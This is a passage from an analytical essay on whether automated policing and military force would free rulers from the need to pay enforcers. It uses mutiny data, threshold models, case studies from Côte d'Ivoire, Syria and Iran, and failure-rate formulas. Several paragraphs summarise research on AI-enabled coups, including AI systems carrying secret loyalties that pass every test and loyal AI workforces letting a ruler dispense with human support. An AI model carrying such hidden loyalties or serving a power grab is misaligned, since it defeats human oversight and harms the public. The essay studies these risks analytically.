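# Slow Decay or Sudden Mutiny: Whether Automated Enforcement Frees Rulers from Fiscal Crises

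## The fiscal check on rulers and the two claims about machines

A ruler relies on soldiers and police to arrest his opponents, guard his buildings and break up crowds, and they expect wages. The *fiscal check* is the limit on a ruler that comes from having to pay these enforcers. It works even without free elections or independent courts, because it depends on the budget rather than on law. A ruler whose revenue collapses, perhaps after a lost war or a fall in the price of his country's main export, soon runs up *arrears* (overdue pay and bills), and some of the people he owes are armed.

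In the theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a leader stays in power by satisfying a *winning coalition*, the group whose support he needs. He draws this coalition from a larger *selectorate*, the people who have some say in who rules. Armed men belong to almost any autocrat's coalition because they can remove him themselves or let someone else do it.

The fiscal check also shapes what a ruler does in good years. If he must meet a payroll every month, he has a reason to protect the economy he taxes and to bargain with taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions by small steps, follows Charles Tilly, a historian of state formation, in tracing more responsive government partly to the state's need for its citizens' taxes, labour and military service. The paper also describes an exception,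 *rentier states*, which rely on outside income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens, and spend part of the money on keeping elites and the army loyal. The ruler of such a state still has to pay his soldiers, and a slump in the oil price can leave him unable to do so, just as a tax revolt can for other rulers.

### Mutiny, desertion, defection and coup

Soldiers whose pay is four months late might mutiny, desert, defect or stage a coup. A *mutiny* is collective disobedience by troops for aims other than taking power, as when a garrison refuses to march until it is paid. *Desertion* is leaving the force individually without joining its opponents, as when men slip home in ones and twos to feed their families. *Defection* is refusing to defend the ruler or siding with his opponents, as when troops stand aside for a hostile crowd at the palace or join it. A *coup* is a sudden and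 illegal seizure of power from inside the state, as when a colonel sends two companies to the radio station and announces a new government.

These differences matter to a ruler who is short of cash. He can meet mutineers' demands if he can find the means, but deserters make no demands, and he learns of them when they go missing. Soldiers can defect only if there is an opponent to join, so a ruler without a challenger may lose their goodwill and not suffer for it until one appears.

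Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguished two kinds of coup in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview with Filan. In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes power abruptly. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on his own power, often over years, as happened in Venezuela. Only a military coup threatens the ruler, and "coup" on its own means a military coup from here on.

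Davidson also described Naunihal Singh's theory, from *Seizing Power*, of why coups succeed. In this theory, soldiers do not want to fight their own country's soldiers, so each tries to join the winning side, judging which that is by what the others seem to be doing. Many may dislike the ruler but obey him because they expect the rest to obey. A plotter who persuades them that the outcome is already settled can take control of an army with the support of perhaps a tenth of it. If Singh is right, an army's loyalty can seem solid one day and collapse the next, which is the best theoretical reason to expect human forces to fail all together. But his subject is coups, and applying the theory to soldiers who want their back pay would need separate evidence.

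### How far machines enforce rule today

*Automated enforcement* means surveillance, policing and armed force in which machines and software do most of the work. Parts of it exist in late 2026. States run camera networks, use software to recognize faces in the footage, and fly drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, treats AI video surveillance as an established practice. No state relies on machines alone. People decide how to respond to alerts, make arrests, and launch and repair drones. Armies also depend on people. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that military AI systems of the time only followed instructions, and that human operators were responsible for the legality of what the systems did.

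No one has yet observed a fully automated force running out of money. The available evidence comes from cases that resemble one in some respect, namely unpaid armies, neglected surveillance systems, drone units, and the skilled technicians on whom modern militaries already depend. Any of these comparisons can mislead, so each needs its own justification.

### How the argument developed

An early form of the worry was about soldiers' consciences more than their pay. Human Rights Watch (2012), working with a Harvard clinic, called on governments to stop the development of fully autonomous weapons. One reason it gave was that such weapons would undermine the non-legal checks on killing civilians, since a machine feels no compassion for its victims and an autocrat could turn it on his own people.

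Heather Roff made the argument about money in March 2016, in an essay on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. She observed that the debate over autonomous weapons was almost entirely about war between states, and turned to what an authoritarian government might do with them at home. Her reasoning starts from the coalition theory. Leaders stay in power by rewarding those who keep them there, and above all they must satisfy the people who carry out their violence. Human enforcers are corruptible, insincere and fickle, she argues, so every system of terror so far has been precarious. A ruler with autonomous weapons, linked to systems that track people's movements and recognise their faces, would owe his enforcers no wages, status or favours. He could then intimidate the rest of his coalition instead of rewarding it.

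Roff took up two objections. The first was that rulers need large bureaucracies, and bureaucrats want rewards. She granted this, but replied that past experience is a poor guide because every earlier system of oppression relied on human beings. The second was that people eventually rise up against terror. She replied that they may or may not, depending on the regime, its technology and its access to free resources or foreign aid. That last condition matters a good deal here because a ruler with free resources is the least likely to miss a payroll. Roff expected autocrats to find the weapons "cost effective", but she did not ask what it costs to maintain them or who would do it.

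A reader who commented under the essay came closer to that, suggesting a less distant version in which riot-control robots still need a good deal of remote supervision. The operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, work in a handful of places and leave digital records of everything they did, while a few armed loyalists watched many unarmed operators. The ruler would still depend on people, but on fewer of them, and he could see what they were doing.

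Nine years later the argument returned in three works about AI, all published in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues noted that even totalitarian states need human agents to staff the security apparatus, and that this restrains governments in two ways. The apparatus can overthrow a government that antagonises it, or let others do so, and its members can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. They added that if AI systems come to produce much of the taxable income, the state also needs its citizens' productivity less and drifts toward the position of a rentier state. They also mentioned that AI may have a high initial price but a long-run cost advantage over human bureaucrats, which gives governments a fiscal motive to automate office work. But their account of the security apparatus does not cover repairs, spare parts or what happens when the budget fails.

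*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* briefly restates the coalition argument. Citing Bueno de Mesquita, it argues that dictators now need supporters who can abandon them, and that a police force and army of loyal drones and robots would end that need. It adds that a regime could prevent loyalty from drifting by storing a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. This works for software, but drone batteries still wear out.

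A footnote about industrial growth in the paper puts the price of the best humanoid robots at about $100,000 and allows $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation, in order to show how quickly a robot worker would pay for itself. For a robot police force, the same numbers would mean spending a quarter of the purchase price every year. A ruler could not put off some of that spending, such as electricity, for long, but he could skip other parts for a while and see no difference.

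*AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, is the fullest of the three. It starts from the observation that "even dictators rely on others" and argues that AI could end this reliance in three ways. Institutional leaders could have an AI workforce made loyal to them alone, developers could build in secret loyalties that pass every test, and a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. After taking power, a ruler could replace even his closest allies. All of this assumes AI far beyond that of early 2025, as the paper states. The paper focuses on how someone seizes power and says much less about how he pays for it afterwards. The only running cost in the main text is Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour, with the purchase price spread over its working life, and that this might fall below $1 with mass production. A robot running around the clock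 would cost about $158,000 a year at the first rate and less than $9,000 at the second. At $18 an hour, a robot on constant duty is not cheap compared with a conscript. At $1 it may be, but an hourly average cannot show what happens in the months after a treasury stops paying.

The three 2025 works are not independent of one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses the disempowerment paper and refers readers to the research on coups, and all three rely on the same idea, that a ruler is held in check by the people he needs. Their agreement shows that the idea is persuasive but adds little evidence that it is right about money.

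### The two premises

Once upkeep enters the account, the simple form of the argument fails. Machines want no wages, but they need parts, power and repairs, and these cost money. Behind them stands a *maintenance cadre*, the technicians and engineers without whom the machines stop working. To conclude that automation frees a ruler from fiscal crises, one has to claim something further about how machines fail, and something about the people who look after them. None of the four works sets these claims out. They are what the argument needs in order to go through:

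1. Machines without funds fail independently of one another, gradually and unseen, while unpaid soldiers fail together and at once.
2. The maintenance cadre is small, so a ruler can pay it in full during a crisis, and full pay secures its loyalty.

An invented budget shows how the two fit together. Suppose a ruler spends 100 on enforcement in a normal year, and a crisis leaves him 30. If the whole 100 was wages, he can pay fewer than a third of his men, and the rest find out by the end of the month. If 10 went to technicians and 90 to parts, power and replacements, he can pay every technician on time and still have 20 for the machines. The force then shrinks as equipment wears out. The *minimum effective force* is the smallest number of working machines or serving soldiers that can still put down a challenge, and the *holdout time* is how long the force stays above that number.

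Each premise combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. Machines might fail gradually but visibly, with dead cameras on every corner, or they might fail together. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that if one AI project designs most military systems, a small number of shared flaws could let an attacker into most of them. Desertion is by definition individual, so an unpaid army can also shrink gradually.

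Employing only a few technicians does not guarantee their loyalty. Roff listed status alongside pay among the things enforcers want, and the 2012 worry about conscience applies to engineers as much as to riflemen. People who are hard to replace also have *hold-up power*, meaning they can demand more by threatening to stop work. Technicians may also face fewer obstacles to a coup than arms manufacturers do. When Filan asked why arms manufacturers do not stage coups with their own weapons, Davidson answered that they need soldiers to use the weapons and that several rival suppliers would have to collude. Automation removes the need for soldiers, and a ruler who saves money by keeping his technical staff small and concentrated may also remove the rivalry.

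If both premises hold, the ruler can, at least for a time, miss payments that would once have lost him his army. Automation has *removed* the fiscal check if no crisis can end his regime, which is roughly the simple argument's conclusion. It has *weakened* the check if fewer crises end his regime than before, and *delayed* it if a long enough crisis still brings him down, but later than it would have with soldiers. How much a delay helps a ruler depends on how long his crises last and whether his revenue recovers before the machines run down.

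## How unpaid soldiers come to mutiny, desert or stay

Unpaid soldiers have different debts, savings and officers, so the claim that they all stop obeying at once needs an explanation of why they would act on the same day. The usual explanation starts from the fact that disobedience is very dangerous for one man but much less so for a thousand.

### Why one man's choice depends on the rest

Suppose a regime can catch and punish 20 men. If 20 soldiers mutiny, each of them goes to prison. If 2,000 mutiny, each runs a risk of 1 in 100. Let *a* be the number of men the regime can punish, *m* the number who mutiny, *g* the value to a soldier of getting the pay he is owed, and *L* what punishment would cost him. Joining is worth the risk when

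*g* > *L* × *a* / *m*, which is the same as *m* > *a* × *L* / *g*.

The right-hand side is his *threshold*, the number of mutineers above which he gains by joining. If prison would be as bad for him as losing 100 months' pay and the regime owes him two months, his threshold is 20 × 100 / 2, or 1,000 men. It falls to 500 after four unpaid months and to 200 after ten. A garrison can therefore come closer to mutiny each month as the unpaid wages grow, even if no soldier has acted yet.

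The formula leaves out loyalty, shame and belief. It also assumes that mutineers get paid and that men who stay in barracks do not. Soldiers who expect only punishment may never mutiny over arrears. Maggie Dwyer, a political scientist who has interviewed mutineers across West Africa, gave an example in a lecture that The Broker summarised. Nigerian soldiers on a regional peacekeeping mission had far worse conditions than the other contingents, but they did not rebel when they came home, because they knew their government was too rigid to bargain.

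Desertion works in a similar way. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) describes Farhan al-Khouli, a Syrian conscript who left the army twice. The first time, he went alone and a patrol caught him. He spent 52 days in prison before the army sent him to an outpost near the rebel-held city of Idlib. In November 2024, as rebels advanced on the outpost, he walked away in civilian clothes. "When they saw one person flee, everyone started to toss their weapons and run," he said. Two weeks later he was working at a stable in Damascus.

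Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how much a crowd's behavior depends on the way thresholds vary within it, a threshold being the number of others who must act before a person will join them. His example was a riot, but the model also applies to a company of 100 soldiers. If the first soldier has a threshold of 0, the second 1, the third 2, and so on up to 99, the first refuses to parade, the second joins him, the third joins them both, and eventually all 100 mutiny. If the second soldier's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still refuses to parade, but nobody joins him, because no one else will act on the example of one man. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An officer who interviewed every soldier in both companies would find them almost identical and would have no good way to tell which one was about to mutiny.

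By the same arithmetic, one more missed payday can spread a protest from one man to his whole company. Suppose that, in the company where one man protests alone, another month without pay lowers every threshold above zero by one. The thresholds are now 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 98. The first man acts, two follow him, two more follow them, and so on until the whole company has joined, though all but the first man sat through the previous missed payday. But if the officers arrest the first man before anyone sees him, nobody else moves, which is one reason armies look so hard for ringleaders.

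A missed payday is an unusually good signal for coordinating a mutiny. It angers everyone on the payroll on the same date, whereas a brutal sergeant angers only one platoon. Each man also knows that the others have not been paid, which gives him a reason to expect them to act. Singh's theory of coups rests on this kind of expectation. A ruler can weaken the signal by paying some units and making others wait. The model also assumes that soldiers can see how many have already joined, which men in scattered outposts often cannot.

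### Counting mutinies

The Military Mutinies and Defections Database, the widest count, lists 460 mutinies worldwide from 1945 to 2018. It draws on news articles and records whether each mutiny involved violence by the soldiers, civilian deaths or defections. Statistical tests on these events found that mutinies were more likely in long or bloody civil wars, in times of protest, and under rulers who had taken precautions against coups, such as setting rival forces against one another. Those precautions make it harder for officers to seize power together, but they seem to make ordinary soldiers angrier.

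For *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018*, Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2021) searched news databases, regional newsletters and academic work and found 191 possible mutinies. They checked each one independently and kept 159, marking nine as less certain. They counted a revolt that spread to several towns as one mutiny, and counted a later revolt separately only if the earlier mutiny had ended. Dwyer had previously recorded 71 mutinies in 23 West and Central African states between 1960 and 2014. They found evidence for 69 of these and added 35 that Dwyer had missed in the same countries and years. Even careful researchers evidently miss many mutinies, probably including small ones that officers settle quietly.

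Dwyer wrote in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, in January 2017 that the "vast majority" of mutinies involve demands for pay, but she gave no percentage. She warned against treating mutinies as simple pay disputes, because the mutineers she interviewed often blamed late wages on corrupt senior officers and resented the gap in pay and privileges between the ranks. If she is right, a ruler who is short of money can lower the risk of mutiny by cutting his generals' pay along with everyone else's, though he might then lose the generals' support.

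Mutinies can spread within hours or days. Dwyer called them "internally contagious" because units at other bases often share the grievance and copy the revolt. They can also end quickly and start again. In the Central African Republic, one mutiny began on 15 May 1993 and ended the same day with an agreement. A second, over unpaid wages, broke out on 19 May. In Burkina Faso in 2011, soldiers who saw other units win concessions kept up sporadic mutinies for months.

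Few mutinies turn directly into coups. Schiel and colleagues found that eight of the 159 did (5%), counting failed coups. Whether a mutiny makes a later coup more likely is less clear. In their model, the chance of a coup attempt in a given year is about 2.1% one year after a mutiny and 1% ten years after. But the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12) once they also controlled for the time since the last coup attempt. The Broker reported that Dwyer's earlier data did not show that mutinies predict coups.

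These counts have two gaps that matter for the fiscal check. They cover only mutinies, and nobody has counted the missed paydays after which nothing happened, so they cannot show how likely unpaid soldiers are to rebel. Schiel and colleagues did find that mutinies were more likely in poorer countries and in years of weak growth, which is consistent with a link between money and mutiny but falls far short of measuring it. They also deliberately left out desertion, so an army that lost a third of its men one at a time would not appear in their data.

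### Côte d'Ivoire, 2017

On 6 January 2017 soldiers took control of Bouaké, the second-largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, and demanded bonuses, promotions and better living conditions. Many had fought as rebels in the civil war that ended in 2011 and had since joined the national army. Their demand for money was based on promises made years earlier. Within two days the mutiny had reached as many as eight cities.

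The defence minister negotiated with the mutineers on the evening of 7 January. He brought Lieutenant Colonel Issiaka Ouattara, a former rebel commander who probably had more influence over them than the minister did. After the two sides reached a deal, soldiers opened fire outside the house and trapped the delegation until someone mediated. The soldiers then went back to barracks.

In February the special forces mutinied in Adiaké because the January agreement had left them out. Men who had stayed in barracks had received nothing, as the threshold formula assumes, and this gave them a good reason to join the next mutiny early. In May a spokesman for the mutineers, Sergeant Fofana, said they would give up their claim to the rest of the money. Thousands of soldiers took to the streets. In December soldiers again set up roadblocks in Bouaké over unpaid bonuses. The unrest spread to Abidjan,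 the commercial capital, where at least one person died before the two sides settled after four days.

To end the revolts, the government promised about 8,500 soldiers roughly $19,000 each, more than 13 times the country's income per head. Schiel and colleagues put the total at $150 million to $160 million. A collapse in cocoa prices had already hurt the economy. President Alassane Ouattara stayed in power and won another term in 2020.

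The soldiers behaved like creditors. They held cities, but they wanted the government to survive because overthrowing it would have put their money at risk. That gives a ruler with some credit left a way out of a mutiny. A ruler with none is worse off, as Côte d'Ivoire had already seen. In December 1999 about 50 soldiers in Abidjan protested over unpaid bonuses from a peacekeeping mission. Negotiations failed, and the protest grew into a coup that removed President Henri Konan Bédié. The later mutiny involved thousands of soldiers and did not bring down the government, but two cases in one country cannot show that the bargaining made the difference.

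### Invergordon, 1931

On 10 September 1931, during a run on the pound, the British government announced cuts in public pay. The pay of a Royal Navy able seaman on the older scale was to fall from four shillings a day to three. The Atlantic Fleet reached Invergordon, in the north of Scotland, the next day, and many of its sailors learned of the cuts from newspapers. They held meetings ashore on 13 and 14 September, and on the morning of 15 September the crews of several of the largest ships refused to put to sea. Accounts usually put the number of mutineers at about a thousand. The mutiny ended by the night of 16 September, after the Admiralty ordered the ships to their home ports and promised to look into cases of hardship. The government then limited the cut to 10%.

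The refusal took one morning, but it came five days after the announcement. Sailors from different ships also needed somewhere to meet, and they had the canteen ashore. The mutiny still came sooner than "in a day" implies, because the navy had not missed a payment and the sailors acted on news of a cut that had not yet reached anyone's wages. A ruler who has to announce a cut may face a mutiny while he still has money in the treasury.

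Invergordon is a poor guide to whether a mutiny can bring down a ruler. The sailors did not try to take power, they carried on with routine duties on several ships, and the government they served won a large election victory the following month. But the mutiny did make the fiscal crisis worse. News of it alarmed foreign holders of sterling, and Britain left the gold standard on 21 September. Rulers who borrow abroad have to worry about how their lenders will react to a mutiny, as well as about the mutineers.

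### Syria, 2024

Inflation eroded the pay of Bashar al-Assad's soldiers, but the army had no mutiny like Invergordon because there was no single payday on which the money stopped. Decrees in 2021 roughly doubled military salaries, but prices more than doubled that year and the Syrian pound kept falling, so the rise was soon worth little. By 2024 Khouli was earning 500,000 pounds a month, about $40, and he sometimes spent all of it on food because others had looted the rations before they arrived. A ruler who pays in a collapsing currency defaults on his soldiers gradually, which leaves them no particular date on which to act together.

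They left individually. Soldiers with money bribed their officers for permanent leave, which cost about $100, or two and a half months of Khouli's pay. Other officers sent men home and kept their salaries, so the state was paying for soldiers it did not have. Khouli's outpost should have had nine men but had three, and his superiors did not trust one of the three with a gun. An Iraqi militia commander near Aleppo told Reuters that one platoon had only eight of its 30 soldiers. Reuters could not verify Khouli's account or establish how many men remained in the army. If his account is typical, the men who stayed at the front were often those who could not afford the bribe, and the army had no reason to think them especially loyal.

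Deliberate reforms also shrank the Syrian army. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, written during the rebel offensive of late 2024, cites research by Muhsen al-Mustafa showing that the government discharged nearly 25,000 reservists between 2023 and May 2024 and let as many as 3,000 officers go. On Facebook pages where soldiers complained anonymously, one poster blamed a senior officer's thefts and abuse for more than 30 desertions from a single battalion.

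The rebels attacked on 27 November 2024. The next day the high command ordered all troops to full readiness, and desertions increased. Aleppo, the second city, fell on 29 November without a major fight. On 4 December Assad decreed a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, which would have given someone on Khouli's pay another $20 a month if he stayed in power. Hama fell the next day and Damascus on 8 December, 11 days after the attack began. In Côte d'Ivoire a promise of money had ended a mutiny because the soldiers expected the government to survive, but Syrian soldiers no longer expected that.

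How much of this was about pay is debatable. For eight days in February 2020, the same army fought under Turkish air and artillery strikes with little Russian support. It lost more than 400 soldiers, but its lines largely held. By 2024, many of the Iranian advisers and fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, who had run much of its command had left. Russian officers had withdrawn from the front, and senior Syrian officers led from the rear. Syria Revisited gives these changes at least as much weight as corruption. It also notes that some small units stood and fought, and that the official death notices included many captains.

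Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, goes further and treats low morale and desertion as symptoms. In his view, rival intelligence services had dominated and fragmented the army for decades, and it survived the civil war because those services forced soldiers to fight and shared out some of the money they extracted from the economy. This last point is in tension with the rest of his argument, because it means money helped hold the army together. Better pay might have kept more men at their posts, but it would not have replaced the missing commanders. Syria is good evidence that an underpaid army can decay over years and then collapse in days, but weaker evidence that pay alone caused the collapse.

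### Iran, 2026

Iran is the closest current test of the fiscal check, but the reporting on it is poor because almost every source takes a side. Mass protests over inflation and a falling currency began in December 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026), the regime killed tens of thousands of people within a few days to suppress the protests. The commanders who ran earlier crackdowns now run the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the Islamic Republic alongside the regular army. An opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle, *The Islamic Republic is preparing for civil war to cling to power*, reports that the regime temporarily lost control of Tehran, Mashhad and Shiraz on 8 and 9 January, even after the IRGC sent in infantry. The regime nearly had too few enforcers, but enough of them obeyed to suppress the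 protests.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first strikes. The first detailed report of trouble with police pay was Iran International's *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026), published on 17 March. Iran International is a Persian-language outlet based in London and opposed to the Islamic Republic, and its sources were anonymous. They said that some units of the Special Units Command, the riot police, had been told of salary problems for the third time that year. (The Iranian year ends in March, so this may mean three times in twelve months.) Some men then refused to attend pro-government gatherings, which disrupted deployments in several major cities. Some army personnel had gone unpaid for a second month. Senior commanders accused the Guards of using a crisis at Bank Sepah, a state bank,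 to weaken the police.

If true, that accusation would mean that the police were competing with another armed force to be paid first, and losing. It would also explain why some units were paid late and others were not, which is how a ruler would avoid giving all his soldiers the same signal at once.

Israel National News repeated a more dramatic claim from Iran International, that about 350 police officers abandoned one base and that desertion reached 90% in some units. Neither figure has independent confirmation, and bombing could also explain the empty bases. In Liberties' *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (2026), an anonymous riot police officer said in April that hardly anyone stayed on the bases because of the bombing, and that the men were spread out in places such as hospitals and shopping centres. He described fear and anger, but he was still serving. The state-aligned Tehran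 Times, in *Iran’s leader praises police as a 'key pillar of national security'*, reported a message from the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, saying that police kept working from streets and vehicles when they could not use their stations. Police probably did move out of their bases and keep working, because an officer who feared for his life and a ruler praising his loyal police had opposite reasons to say so.

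Warnings about money grew through the spring and summer. Ma (2026), in *Iran's crumbling economy is the regime's greatest weakness*, cited an insider close to the Iranian establishment who told Reuters that the authorities would have trouble making payroll without new funds. In August, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that it would be better to end the war now, and the speaker of parliament warned that Iran could not endure if its people were hungry, however strong its military (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update, August 28, 2026*, 2026). The same month, Bitsoff (2026), in *Washington's economic war on Iran starts in Dubai, not Beijing* for Iran International, cited reports from across the country of wages months overdue.

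In mid-October the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the Guards were not paying their troops and that allied militias were withholding wages to send money back to the Guards. By his account, a US naval blockade had stopped at least $25 billion of Iranian oil exports. *Iran is running out of money and can't even pay its troops* (Ma, 2026), which reported the claim, put inflation near 90%. Cooper was commanding one side of the war, and Iran denied that the Guards could not pay, according to *Iran rejects US claims of IRGC cash shortage* (UA.News), which relayed Al Jazeera's reporting. In that reporting, the analyst Michael Knights said that Hezbollah and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Lebanon and Yemen, had financial problems but still received payments from Tehran.

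Later reports gave Cooper some support. *Iran delays salaries for IRGC under weight of US pressure* (Ali, 2026), in a strongly pro-Israel outlet, quoted one Guards member's family as saying that he and his colleagues had waited months for their salaries. *Iran's Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks* (Hussein, 2026), in the US-funded outlet Alhurra, cited five sources, among them fighters and fighters' relatives, who said that most fighters in three Iran-aligned Iraqi militias had gone unpaid for at least two months. The accounts from Hussein's sources are better evidence than an admiral's statement, but they concern Iraqis and provide little evidence about the men who police Tehran.

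The reports make it likely that some Iranian security personnel were paid late during 2026. They do not establish how many, for how long, or whether these included the units that matter most for the regime's survival. The regime did have money for other things. Reuters' *Iran's hidden web of military agencies* (2026) traced at least $2 billion in imports of hardware, explosives and heavy trucks since January 2025, through agencies tied to the defence ministry. Some of that money was spent before the war and the blockade, but if the government fell behind on wages while it was buying missile parts, it was putting weapons ahead of pay.

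The Islamic Republic was still in power in late November. On 26 November, according to Reuters' *Iran's supreme leader urges Guards-linked Basij volunteers to broaden social reach*, Khamenei called on the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, to draw in more supporters. The closest thing to a mutiny in any of these accounts is the refusals in March to attend rallies. If the reports of arrears are right, parts of Iran's security forces kept working for months without pay. We can learn little about arrears from Iran if the reports are wrong, but in either case the evidence doesn't support the claim that unpaid soldiers fail at once.

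They may have stayed for several reasons. Men who shot protesters in January may fear a new government more than they miss their wages. Militants in the south-east have attacked the regime, but a riot policeman in Tehran has no obvious opposing army to join. Some of the Basij serve from conviction, and the regime draws on the committed minority first. Conscripts serve because the law obliges them to. Their pay is low even in normal times, according to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026). These explanations are guesses from the outside, and all could be true at once. Each would raise a soldier's threshold for mutiny or desertion, but not permanently.

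### The slow part and the fast part

The time from the start of the trouble over pay to the first collective act was five days at Invergordon and several years in both Côte d'Ivoire and Syria. In Iran, at least eight months had passed by late November without a general revolt. The time from the first collective act to the peak of the failure was a morning at Invergordon, two days in Côte d'Ivoire and 11 days in Syria. These four cases can't establish a general rule, because they were chosen for being well known and the list leaves out mutinies that fizzled out. Still, in all three cases outside Iran the failure peaked soon after the first collective act, and the time before that act varied so widely that nobody could plan around it.

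The threshold model would produce this pattern. Debts, hunger and contempt for officers slowly lower soldiers' thresholds, at first with no visible effect. Then a newspaper report, a rebel convoy or another empty pay packet prompts the first few men to act, and the rest follow within days.

The premise that unpaid soldiers fail together and at once is therefore about half right. Their collapse can be sudden, but the loss of loyalty and manpower before it can take years, and much of it happens one man at a time. That loss is as gradual as the decline that proponents of automation expect of machines. The main difference is how one failure affects the next. A soldier who deserts makes it safer for others to follow, whereas one camera's breakdown does not cause others to break down, although cameras that share a power supply may fail together.

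Rulers can reverse a mutiny with money, but desertion is harder to undo. The Ivorian soldiers returned to barracks with their weapons, training and units intact, and the government had its army back as soon as it agreed on a price. By the time Assad raised his soldiers' pay, many had thrown away their uniforms and gone home.

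## How a machine force runs down when upkeep stops

Unlike an unpaid soldier, who can decide to go home, a camera whose repair contract has lapsed keeps working until a part fails, and then it stays broken. How fast a machine force shrinks without money therefore depends on which bills the ruler has stopped paying and how often the machines break.

### What stops when the money stops

Cameras, drones and computers need electricity and data links every day, so a ruler who stops paying for these loses the use of his machines almost at once. He can put off repairs more easily. If 20 cameras break each week and go unrepaired, a network of 8,000 still has nearly 7,000 working after a year. If he stops buying spare parts, technicians can keep making repairs until the stock runs out. He can put off replacing old machines for years, although the force becomes less reliable as it ages.

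The damage from skipping software updates is harder to measure. A camera with old software still sends pictures, but the programs that recognise faces and number plates have to suit the disguises and plates that people currently use. Anwar, Waqar and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Safe Cities in Increasing Public Safety*, describe such a mismatch in Lahore, Pakistan. Cameras that the police installed in 2016 could not read number plates of a 2006 design, so the police had to work with the excise department on new, larger plates. Changing either the plates or the cameras costs money.

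A small network can fail completely when nobody pays for any of this. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, visited a police camera scheme that had not worked at all for four months. The plan called for four mechanics and two operators, but the scheme had only ever had one operator. Some of the cables were missing, and the operator had recently picked one of the cameras off the ground at a road junction.

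### The decay formula

The simplest model assumes that nobody repairs anything, that machines fail independently, and that each has the same chance of failing in any given week, whatever its age. The force then loses a fixed share of its remaining machines each week, so the losses are largest at the start. Let *N*₀ be the number of machines working when upkeep stops, *N*(*t*) the number still working after *t* years, and *λ* the yearly failure rate. Then

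*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^(−*λt*).

The *half-life* is the time it takes for half the machines to fail, which is ln 2 / *λ*, or about 0.69 / *λ*. To find the holdout time *T*, set the number still working equal to the minimum effective force, *K*, and solve for the time:

*T* = ln(*N*₀ / *K*) / *λ*.

Suppose a ruler has 8,000 machines, needs 4,000 of them, and faces a failure rate of 25% a year. He has about 6,200 left after one year, 4,900 after two and 3,800 after three. His holdout time is ln 2 / 0.25, or about 2.8 years. (The first year costs him 22% rather than 25% because the failure rate applies to a force that is already shrinking. If he lost a full quarter in the first year, *λ* would be 0.29 and he would hold out for 2.4 years.)

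Holdout time grows with the logarithm of the force's size, so spare machines are a poor way to prepare for a long crisis. Doubling the force to 16,000 adds one half-life, raising holdout time to 5.5 years, but the next 2.8 years take another 16,000 machines. Halving the failure rate also gives 5.5 years, with no extra machines. Reliable machines are therefore a better buy unless they cost more than twice as much.

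Few rulers would stop all repairs. If the ruler can still afford *r* repairs a year, the force shrinks only until failures equal repairs, which happens at *r* / *λ* machines. In the example, 2,000 repairs a year keep all 8,000 machines working and 1,000 a year keep 4,000 working, so half the normal repair budget would let him hold out indefinitely. With 500 repairs a year he would hold out for 4.4 years, compared with 2.8 years with none. Paying only half of his soldiers is more dangerous because the unpaid half still have weapons, whereas the broken half of a camera network is no danger to him.

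### What changes the curve

Technicians can strip broken machines to repair others. Suppose each machine has two essential parts that fail equally often, and that any part fits any machine. Technicians can then take the working power supply from a machine with a dead lens and put it in one with a dead power supply. If they make every useful swap, the number of working machines falls at the same rate as the number of working parts of each type. That is half the rate without swaps, so the holdout time doubles to 5.5 years. Real gains would be smaller because removing parts takes labour and breaks some of them. Stripping also gains nothing if every machine fails for the same reason, such as a worn-out battery. When the money returns, the ruler has to replace the stripped machines entirely.

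Ageing changes the curve in a less convenient way. The simple formula treats a ten-year-old camera as no more likely to fail than a new one, which is wrong for batteries, motors and anything else that wears. Engineers often use a formula named after Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer, which lets the failure rate rise with age:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^(−(*t*/*η*)^*β*).

*η* sets how long the machines last and *β* how strongly failures cluster in old age. With *β* = 1 this is the simple formula. With *β* = 3 and the same average life of four years, a new force of 8,000 loses about 90 machines in the first year but about 3,900 between the end of the third year and the end of the fifth. It takes 4 years to fall to 4,000, instead of 2.8. But if the machines are already three years old when the money stops, 8,000 working machines fall to 4,000 in a year and a half. A ruler who bought his whole force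 in one boom may see it wear out during the next slump.

People also learn to avoid or destroy the machines. Once opponents know which masks defeat an old face-recognition program, working cameras no longer identify them. If the force loses a further 25% of its usefulness each year this way, the two rates add up to 50% and the holdout time halves to 1.4 years. Breakage may also rise when the ruler most needs the machines. Ilyas (2021), in *CCTV systems around Lahore remain blind*, cited sources who said protesters in Lahore smashed the police cameras on main roads first because they feared the police would identify them afterwards.

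### Lahore, 2019–20

The Lahore cameras are the best-documented case of a large enforcement network losing its upkeep. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei built the network for the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, a police body, and finished installing it in 2018. Officers still have to make the arrests, so the case can show how machines wear out, but not how a fully automated force would behave.

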